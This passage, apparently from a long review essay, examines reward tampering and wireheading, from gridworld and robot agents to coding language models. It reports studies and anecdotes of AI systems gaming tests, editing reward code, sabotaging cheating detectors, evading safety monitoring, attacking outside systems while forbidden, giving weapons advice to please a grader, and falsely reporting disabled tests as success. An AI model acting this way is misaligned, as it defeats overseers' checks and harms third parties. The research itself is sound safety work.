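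Cohen also suspects that evolution has given people specific defences against cheating their own reward systems. People who are full could keep enjoying the taste of food by chewing it and spitting it out, but most find the idea disgusting and pointless. If that disgust is an instinct, the designers of an AI would have to build in something like it for each trick they wanted the AI to find repulsive.

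## Experiments with small agents and learned world models

Yudkowsky has set out what a machine would have to do to show that it had learned a goal about the causes of its sense data instead of a goal about the data. His test has five parts:

- (a) The machine has a causal model of its environment.
- (b) It can learn concepts about any level of that model, including its own sense data.
- (c) It can learn a goal and pursue it.
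- (d) It has some way to spoof its senses or make fake versions of objects.
- (e) It pursues only the real version of its goal, even when it could spoof itself.

Part (e) is the result that matters, and the other parts keep a machine from passing too easily. A greenhouse AI will grow strawberries whatever its goal is if it has no pictures within reach or doesn't know what a picture does to a webcam. If designers wrote the goal themselves, or built the machine so that it could only have goals about objects, its good behaviour would be evidence about their design, not about what machines learn. Part (d) probably needs strengthening, because a machine may be able to spoof its own inputs without ever finding out that it can. A convincing demonstration would also show that the machine knew the spoofing would work.

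We can also learn something from a machine that does spoof its own inputs, but how much depends on how it came to do so. It may have used its world model to work out how, or it may have found the behavior by chance during training and repeated it because it was rewarded.

### Gridworlds with a shortcut

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) provides browser demonstrations of agents that approximate AIXI in small mazes. In one maze, the agent looks for a hidden dispenser that gives rewards. Another tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10^16, the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the tile comes within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same enormous reward.

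Majha and colleagues added tiles with other effects. One replaces the reward function, another replaces the observations so that the agent seems to be surrounded by gold, and a third replaces the function that produces the observations. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use these tiles, but those that planned far enough ahead used them consistently.

These agents fail part (c) of the test. They learn where the dispenser is, but not what goal to pursue, because their programmers designed them to maximise expected reward. They also don't discover the trick through training, since they know everything about the maze from the start except the dispenser's position. The demonstrations confirm what Ring and Orseau predicted for agents of this design with their delusion box. They also show that an agent can behave well because its planning horizon is short, since a tile seven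 steps away had no effect on Aslanides's agent.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested agents that learn by trial and error. In their tomato-watering task, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step of a 100-step episode. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and it sees every tomato as watered. A separate score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

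The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to spoof their observations with the bucket and neglected the tomatoes. But the agents were small networks with no world model to plan with, so they fail parts (a) and (b). They probably had no concept of a tomato apart from its appearance, and nothing in their training could have supplied one. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket is not an ingenious sprinkler that waters everything at once. The rewards are the same either way. The result shows that ordinary reinforcement learning will settle on a sensory substitute if the agent comes across one and has no data that separates it from the real goal. It leaves open what an agent would do if it had learned to care about watering before it encountered the bucket, which is the case Turner's argument concerns.

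In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the same task to language models, whose pretraining text includes a great deal about tomatoes and buckets. The models received the grid as text and had no further training on the task. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.26, while its true score was 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an observed reward of 7.78 and a true score of 3.78. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both and watered the most tomatoes.

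Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps consistent with exploiting the bucket, but the gaps are weak evidence that the models preferred it. The prompts listed the available actions but never mentioned tomatoes, watering or reward, and a model that wandered over the bucket's square would also show a gap. An agent that stayed there could have collected about 55, so none of the models settled under the bucket. A high true score can also be misleading. In another of the gridworlds, which tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to pick up.

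### A reward with a ceiling

If tampering can only ever gain a small, fixed amount, it might seem hardly worth worrying about. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this idea with a reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent satisfies it. The agent's "drive" *D* is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent gets a reward equal to the fall in its drive, or a penalty if the drive rises. Over a whole episode the rises and falls cancel, which leaves

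total relief = *D*(start) − *D*(end) ≤ 0.75

The agent cannot beat this limit, whatever it does. It also gets a task reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T* if it finishes at step *t* of a possible *T*. In one task, DoorKey, it has 640 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the other, KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

Metoyer let the agent tamper by making an action that normally does nothing reset all three needs to zero. Using this action at the first step earns 0.75 immediately. Using it again only recovers the reward the agent has lost since the last reset as its needs grew. The shortest solution to DoorKey takes 17 steps in a typical layout, which earns a task reward of about 0.98. An agent that resets its needs and then solves the task therefore gets about 1.7 in total, before a small deduction for needs that have grown back, while an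 agent that only resets its needs gets at most 0.75.

So the best policy tampers once or twice and then does the task. Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. With later rewards discounted by 1 per cent per step, such a policy could earn at least 1.46 on every layout.

The trained agents behaved differently. Metoyer trained each agent for two million steps with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training. The runs varied in how fast the needs grew and whether the algorithm rescaled each batch of training signals to a standard size.

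| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With rescaling on, agents that got only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. The extra reward therefore helped when the agents could not reset their needs but did more harm than good when they could.

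These agents behaved almost at random, rather than pressing the button over and over like Olds and Milner's rats. An agent choosing randomly among its seven actions would press on 14 per cent of steps. Depending on rescaling, the typical DoorKey agent pressed on 6 or 10 per cent of steps when its needs grew slowly, and on 27 or 19 per cent when they grew faster. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. When Metoyer replayed them on the test layouts, their discounted rewards came to about 0.7, less than half of what the best policy could earn.

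Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and provides nearly all the available relief. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then keep the agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with a button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but very few learned to reach it reliably.

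A large enough penalty for pressing the button solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents learned DoorKey, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted 3 of 20 at the higher penalty. Of the 23 hypotheses registered before the runs, the results did not support nine, including this one.

"Wireheading" is too strong a word for what happened. Every DoorKey agent used the button, mostly far more than agents for which it did nothing. But nearly random behaviour is not evidence of a goal, whether about relief or anything else, and these small networks had no model of their own reward. The study is more useful as a warning about arguments from incentives. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, like Cohen's argument, concern what an agent would gain from tampering if it were good at getting reward. In this study, such an agent would have tampered briefly and then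 done the task. The actual agents failed at the task because they were not good at getting reward.

Agents without a button sometimes went wrong in a similar way. When needs grew by 1/30 per step in DoorKey, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, because each pick-up relieved one need, even as the other two grew. At a growth rate of 1/20, agents with this habit averaged less than −1.2 in relief per episode, so they were not gaming the reward successfully. Turner's view that training strengthens whatever came before a reward describes these agents better than any account in which they were maximising reward. The habit did not persist in KeyCorridor, where every agent without a button solved the task.

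### Robots that have to look successful

Robots often get their rewards from a person or program that watches them through a camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case from 2017, in which a simulated robot learned from people's judgements of its attempts to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the evaluators saw the scene from a single angle. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

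Training produced this sensory substitute without anyone planning it. The robot started with random movements, and poses that looked like a grasp became more common because they earned approval. The robot didn't need to know that people were watching. The white lines provided separating data by letting the evaluators see the gap between hand and object, so they could mark a fake grasp as a failure. The fix provides little evidence about what the robot would have done with another illusion that the lines did not expose.

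Researchers now often replace the human evaluator with a vision model, which scores the robot's performance from camera images and an instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an example from a task called Assemble-Nut. A vision-language model checked whether the robot had finished, and it often marked the task complete too early. The agent learned to collect more and more reward from the model without ever completing the assembly.

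*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice. The researchers trained robot policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a vision model called Robometer as the reward. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17 per cent of attempts and a wrong one in 14 per cent. Training raised these figures to 27 and 25 per cent. Anyone watching only the success rate would have thought training was going well. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of success, training raised the success rate to 31 per cent and hardly changed the rate of wrong drawers.

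Robometer had also passed the usual check on a reward model, because it separated successes from failures well overall. In most failures little happens, and Robometer gave those attempts low scores. But it gave opening the wrong drawer an average score of 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.64 for opening the right one. The average over all attempts was 0.32.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards a policy but penalises it for straying from its starting behaviour. If *p*₀ is how often an attempt of some kind occurs at first, *r* its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

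*p* ∝ *p*₀ e^(*r*/β)

With mild training, a kind of attempt becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average of the competing attempts. In the drawer figures, the overall average is 0.32, so the remaining 69 per cent of attempts must average about 0.18. A rough calculation, which treats every attempt of a kind as earning that kind's average and sets 1/β to 2, has the right drawer rising from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and the wrong one from 14 to 23 per cent. Both replace attempts that achieve nothing, even though the right drawer earns slightly more reward than the wrong one.

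The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so researchers can apply it before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check requires labelling 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run includes 5,040.

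They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the scene again and scored the new images with Robometer. The upper drawer, which starts partly open, then looks as if the robot had never pulled it. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.19 on average under this reward, below the overall average of 0.27. They trained all the policies in simulation, then tested the drawer policies on a real robot arm.

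| Reward in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record of success | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer on redrawn images | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

The camera in these experiments worked correctly and showed that the wrong drawer was open. The error was in the reward model's concept of the task, as it is when a wax lump passes for a strawberry. When the researchers asked for the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. The repair works because a simulator gives designers access to the latent state, which they don't have in a real kitchen.

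The drawer policies turn images into movements and have no world model that could contain a goal. They fail parts (a) and (b), so we cannot tell from the experiment whether they "wanted" an open drawer, a high score or neither. The experiment does show that a visual substitute for opening the drawer can become more common during training, alongside actually opening it, even when opening it earns a higher reward.

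### Cheating inside a learned simulator

Some agents practise in a simulator that is a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a simple shooting game in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw. The score is the number of steps survived, up to about 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a network to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's "dream" version of the game.

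In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving in the simulator that kept the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it go out by moving a certain way. No such trick exists in the real game. The controller could also read the simulator's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

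To address this, they raised a setting called temperature, which adds randomness to what happens next in the dream and makes the simulator's mistakes harder to rely on.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The most dramatic result came at a temperature of 0.10, where the monsters in the dream never shot, whatever the controller did, so almost any behaviour got a perfect score. The controller learned nothing about dodging because it had nothing to dodge, so this result is not an example of cheating. At 1.15, its score in the real game was higher than in the dream and well above the 750 that counts as solving the task.

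This differs from holding up a picture, because the controller did nothing to its sensors. It also could not have preferred real survival to dreamed survival, because it was trained only inside the dream. In terms of Yudkowsky's test, it had no concept of an outside world that the simulator was supposed to represent. The experiment is evidence about what optimisation does to a flawed world model, and it supports the earlier worry that planners seek out such flaws.

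Training of this kind has since become much more ambitious. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) surveys systems including Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft inside a model built largely from recorded video and actions. Robotics researchers run into the same problem as Ha and Schmidhuber. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in several comparison runs, robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. Small errors about depth or contact were enough to make a failed grasp look successful in the model, so the policies seemed to improve while their real success rate fell.

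Errors also build up over time. If each predicted step had a 1 per cent chance of going seriously wrong, about 63 per cent of 100-step predictions would contain a serious error, but only about 10 per cent of 10-step ones. *WoVR* (2026) therefore starts many imagined attempts close to the decisive moments of a task instead of at the beginning, so the policy encounters fewer imaginary successes. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second network to estimate how reliable each short piece of predicted video is, and uses the estimate to adjust the reward. A third system in the survey, World-VLA-Loop, runs the updated policy and feeds the results back into the world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy visits. This method comes closest to supplying separating data, since it gathers cases where imagined and real outcomes differ.

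None of these methods is likely to remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. The proof shows only that such a pair of policies exists. Training may not end up with the worse one, and the difference between them may be small. For a looser definition of exploitability, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can stay safe.

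### An agent that ignored the coin

In all these cases, the designers worried that the agent would pursue a signal instead of the real thing. In the video game CoinRun, agents learned to pursue something else entirely. The player runs through a level full of monsters and obstacles, and the only reward comes from reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper's term for this is goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

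Agents can collect many coins this way without looking for them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. When the coin was out of its way, the trained agent went past it.

These agents could not spoof anything, and they did not pursue reward either, since they ran past the coin and missed the only reward in the game. During training, "reach the coin", "get the reward" and "go right" had all led to the same behaviour, and the networks learned to go right. This goal was neither distal nor proximal, and the same would be true of the liking for ripe red objects that the greenhouse AI might acquire.

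Separating data worked well here. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in a level.

That result is encouraging, because a narrow range of examples taught a broader lesson. But the examples separated the coin only from the end of the level, not from its image or from the reward for touching it. Yudkowsky's test would require a way to get the reward without the coin, such as a switch that makes the game register a coin, and an agent with a world model good enough to predict what the switch does. If that agent had learned its goal only from ordinary levels and still went for the coin, that would be the demonstration he asked for.

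## What language models show about the task, the test and the score

Language models come closer to meeting the conditions of Yudkowsky's test than game-playing agents do. They have learned a lot about tests, graders and scores from human writing, and many work in environments where they can interfere with all three. Most of the evidence comes from coding. A developer asks for a program, a test suite runs it on sample inputs, and a grader turns the results into a reward. The test suite and the grader form the channel, as the webcam and the classifier do in the greenhouse.

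### Three things a coding model might pursue

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the test runs it on five lists. A model could write a real sorting function, which does the task, passes the test and gets the score. It could store the five correct answers and look them up, which passes the test without doing the task. Or it could overwrite the file where the grader records its result, which gets the score even if the program doesn't run.

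Doing the task is a distal goal. Passing the test and obtaining the score are both proximal goals, but they are about different points on the channel, like the classifier's report and the number in the memory cell. With good tests and a secure grader, all three goals lead to the same program, so researchers can tell them apart only in situations where they lead to different behaviour.

| Situation | A model that wants to do the task | A model that wants to pass the test | A model that wants the score |
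|---|---|---|---|
| A test contradicts the instructions | Follows the instructions and reports the conflict | Satisfies the test | Satisfies the test |
| The model can edit the file that holds its score | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone | Edits the file |
| The grader rewards something that the user doesn't want and the tests don't check | Does what the user wants | Does whatever passes the tests | Does what the grader rewards |
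| There are no tests and no sign of a grader | Does the task | Has nothing to pass | Looks for a grader or falls back on other habits |

A single observation can still mislead. A model that satisfies a faulty test may think the test shows what the user wants, and one that leaves the score file alone may want the score but expect to get caught changing it. A model can also cheat out of habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" and never thinks about its reward.

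### A reward file and a self-assigned grade

In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues on whether small cheats lead to larger ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded dishonesty. In an early task it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

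The experiment is better evidence that a habit of cheating can spread to new situations than that the model had a settled goal. We would expect a model that wanted the score to edit the reward code, but this model did so only about once in 730 trials. Altering a reward file is also fairly similar to altering a checklist, which training had directly rewarded.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a simpler way to take control of the score. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three conditions:

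| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of quality |
| Honest | Yes | The external measure, whatever grade the model gives |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

They first prove that inflating the grade is the best policy under Selfgrade. Suppose a perfect grade always earns 1, honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1, and each later reward counts for a fraction γ of the one before. Always giving a perfect grade is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing one honest step and then switching to perfect grades is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

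1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*

So every honest step costs the model at least 1 − *r*, however far ahead it plans.

The trained models behaved much as the proof predicts. When Llama summarised articles under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy (overlap with a reference summary) was about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Metoyer's agents could also interfere with their reward, but they never found the best policy. Africa and Ting's models had an easier search because every answer included a grade, so they tried high grades from the start.

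In the Selfgrade condition, the models' grades for summaries exceeded the summaries' true quality by about 0.92. In the Honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing, the gap was still about 0.55, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence rather than a response to the incentive. On film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clear, the gap under Selfgrade was only about 0.20.

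Selfgrade also gives a model no direct reward for writing better summaries, because a bad summary with a perfect grade gets the same reward as a good one. Even so, a model can cheat and still do its task. Mistral got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

These models learned to write high numbers when doing so earned reward. They may have learned a goal of getting reward, or just a habit of writing high numbers. Researchers could test which by telling the trained models that low numbers now earn the reward. Models that had learned the goal would switch at once, while models with only the habit would need more training.

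### When the tests contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench*, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in 2025, separates doing the task from passing the test. They changed the tests in existing coding problems to conflict with the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that counts vowels while a test expects the answer 4 for "banana". No program that follows the instructions can pass, so a model's pass rate is its rate of cheating.

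In a version built from real software repairs, with one test altered in each problem, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote programs that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass. The pass rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and on whether the model could see the tests. Giving models a way to stop and report the conflict made some of them cheat much less.

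This sensitivity to wording makes the result harder to interpret. A programmer who finds a test that contradicts the instructions may reasonably suspect that the instructions are out of date, and some passes could come from models that tried to do the task but misunderstood it. That explanation is less plausible when a model has been told not to cheat. In Anthropic's own evaluation on impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5 per cent of cases without such an instruction and 20 per cent with one, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the findings. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, cheated in 45 per cent of cases without the instruction and 37.5 per cent with it.

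A task can also be possible but easy to cheat on. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents ordinary problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. They looked for cheating by running hidden tests that the agent had never seen, checking whether it had edited the test files, and asking another language model to judge its work. The hidden tests are the most direct check on whether the agent did the task, because a program that only looks up stored answers will fail them. But an honest attempt with a bug will fail them too. Lynch and Rosenfeld found that the judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases and that the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

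None of these measures distinguishes a model whose goal is to pass the tests from one whose goal is the score, because both edit the tests.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI found that o3 and some of its newer models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded or overseen as capabilities training went on. This suggests an interest in the score, but a model may think about a grader and then ignore it, or act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research therefore measured whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

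They used a choice between two ways of building a list in Python, a for-loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward comprehensions and the developer prefers loops. A second copy got the reverse. Simply telling the model what the grader liked would have been less reliable, because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. The measure is

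grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (rate when the grader dislikes them)

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the grader gap would be 60 points. If both copies had followed the developer instead, the gap would be −60 points. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model told only what graders like might assume that users like it too.

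Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when they set other authorities against each other, such as users against the developer. Training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

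The measure was tested on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. The gap changed much less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also thought had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

A preference about coding style does no harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one evaluation, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without that tool. Beliefs about what graders rewarded affected the late-stage model's honesty far more than the early-stage model's. In another example, someone asked a late-stage model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

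This is the best evidence so far for the third row of the table. There was no test to pass, the user had said what they wanted, and the model followed the grader. But the method cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

### What else a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied how learning to cheat affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in its prompt, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's training. One trick was to end the test program early with the code that signals success, so that the grader recorded a pass for tests that had never run.

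The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to tests. It considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

The goal of getting a high score doesn't explain all of this. A model with that goal might sabotage a detector of cheating, but helping criminals wouldn't raise its score. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Learning to cheat when cheating was forbidden seems to have taught the model to play a bad character, which led it to behave badly elsewhere too.

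Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the model's misbehavior. After the researchers trained it on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent, so its conduct in one kind of situation was a poor guide to its conduct in another.

### A model trained on flawed graders

Qi, Wright and colleagues described a much larger experiment at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). They took a model the size of Claude Opus and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus, and consider it a plausible picture of what normal training might have produced if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing and detecting cheating.

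Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on its training tasks, then went much further in tests it had not trained on. Several of these tests simulated real incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. In one, the researchers told the model that it had access to the real internet and was not permitted to target anything outside the evaluation. It described another organisation's systems as real and attacked them anyway. In another, it stole credentials, searched for the answer key and tried to take over the grader.

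A third simulation included notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus read the notes, confirmed that the target appeared to be real, and attacked it to get the answers. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations, so the training on flawed environments made the difference, not just the model's skill or the design of the tests.

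Hacker-Opus's misconduct extended beyond computer security. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Its written reasoning in these cases showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

Without a clear grader, the model refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack, and it refused when someone tried to persuade it to escape from its developers' control. It stopped refusing when the researchers kept the harmful requests the same but made complying appear to earn a score, by telling the model it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment.

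Qi and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus as a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", a model that pursues reward within the current task and does not care about reward afterwards. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or secure rewards beyond the current task. This makes it much less dangerous than the agent in Cohen's argument, which plans far enough ahead to guard its reward against every threat. But it still attacked outside organisations, so planning only within a single task did not make it harmless.

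Of the three objectives, the score best fits Hacker-Opus's behavior. A model whose only goal was to pass its tests would have had no reason to tamper with its reward function. The tampering also counts against Turner's prediction, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that ordinary reinforcement learning will not make a system choose reward over its task. The evidence is weaker than it might be, because the researchers deliberately chose environments that rewarded cheating, which gave the model many chances to learn that the score is what matters.

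The model also seems to have kept other values that governed its behaviour when no score was available. Someone who tested it only in ordinary conversation could not have distinguished it from an honest model, since it behaved just as well there. The researchers report that normal behavioural evaluations made it very hard to tell that anything was wrong. They think auditors will need new techniques, such as ones that examine a model's internal activity.

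It is not clear why misbehaviour spread so widely in MacDiarmid's experiment but stayed within graded tasks in this one. The two experiments started from different models and used different environments. One possibility is that Hacker-Opus treated cheating as part of training, and not as a sign that it was a villain. In a 2025 study by Owain Evans and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations, but not when users explained that they needed the code for a security class. That finding and MacDiarmid's result with permission to cheat offer some support for this explanation. Nobody has shown that this is what happened in Hacker-Opus.

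### Why a model might cheat only when graded

Many people who use AI models every day have noticed a similar divide between how models behave in tests and in ordinary use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (Nostalgebraist, 2026) begins with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated so often in one set of evaluations that the evaluators could not give it a meaningful score. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, used the model almost daily for programming and never saw it cheat. A model that looked for a hidden grader in every request would waste a lot of effort on graders that did not exist, and hardly anyone would pay for it.

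Nostalgebraist explains this by distinguishing two things that reinforcement learning can produce, reflexes and flexible reward-pursuit. A reflex is a fixed behaviour that training once rewarded, such as an irritating turn of phrase. A model may agree that a user dislikes the phrase, explain why, and then use it again. In flexible reward-pursuit, if one way of getting the score fails, the model works out why and tries another. Breaking into a well-defended computer system requires this flexibility, because no fixed sequence of actions would work.

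On this account, models show reflexes everywhere but pursue reward flexibly only when a situation looks like a graded exercise. They can usually recognize an exercise because it tends to have a clearly stated problem and a definite answer, while ordinary requests are messier. Nostalgebraist compares this with someone who learned in school to work out what examiners wanted. That person may use the same knowledge at work without looking for a hidden marking scheme, but go back to the old tactics if they sit another exam.

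A reflex is closer to the habit of Metoyer's agents, which kept picking up and dropping a key when this no longer earned reward. It is not a goal about the task, the test or the score. If most of the bad behaviour that users see is reflexive, we can learn little from it about the models' goals. Nostalgebraist also points out that Carlsmith considered reward-seeking within an episode less worrying than scheming for long-term power, and easier to work with.

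John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested a different explanation in a comment on the essay. He guesses that most of the helpful behaviour of coding agents also comes from reinforcement learning, but with realistic prompts and more complex graders. In his account, a model that can predict exactly what earns the reward pursues it as hard as it can. If the model can't predict this, it does best by acting as if the grader rewards some mixture of what the user intended and what will be useful in the long run, and the easiest way to satisfy that mixture is to do the job well.

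The two explanations predict the same behaviour in most cases but describe different objectives. According to Nostalgebraist, a model in ordinary use has stopped pursuing the score. According to Schulman, it may still be pursuing a score, and helping the user is its best guess at how to get one. Their predictions should differ when a model knows that it is being graded but cannot guess the criteria. Nostalgebraist's account suggests that it would try to find or influence the grader, while Schulman's suggests that it would just do good work.

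*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes an experiment on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a machine will grade the answer or a person will evaluate it. They found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two kinds of prompt, then pushed the model along that direction while it worked on other things. This changed how often it cheated, lied and chose violent actions. Since both prompts in each pair mention an evaluation, the result fits Schulman's idea that the kind of grader matters, though the researchers say they are not sure how to interpret it.

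Readers of Nostalgebraist's essay raised the possibility that supervision matters, since graded exercises usually involve long unsupervised runs, while everyday use involves frequent messages from a person. One reader described telling a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, then leaving it alone for hours. The model reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written fixed answers for 10 others. Nobody was training or evaluating the model, so its goal looks more like passing the tests than obtaining a reward. The example also shows that people can unintentionally create something like a graded exercise. Another reader argued that models cheat fairly often in everyday coding, and Nostalgebraist accepted that this was plausible, since people's experiences depend on how they use the models.

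### The Hugging Face incident

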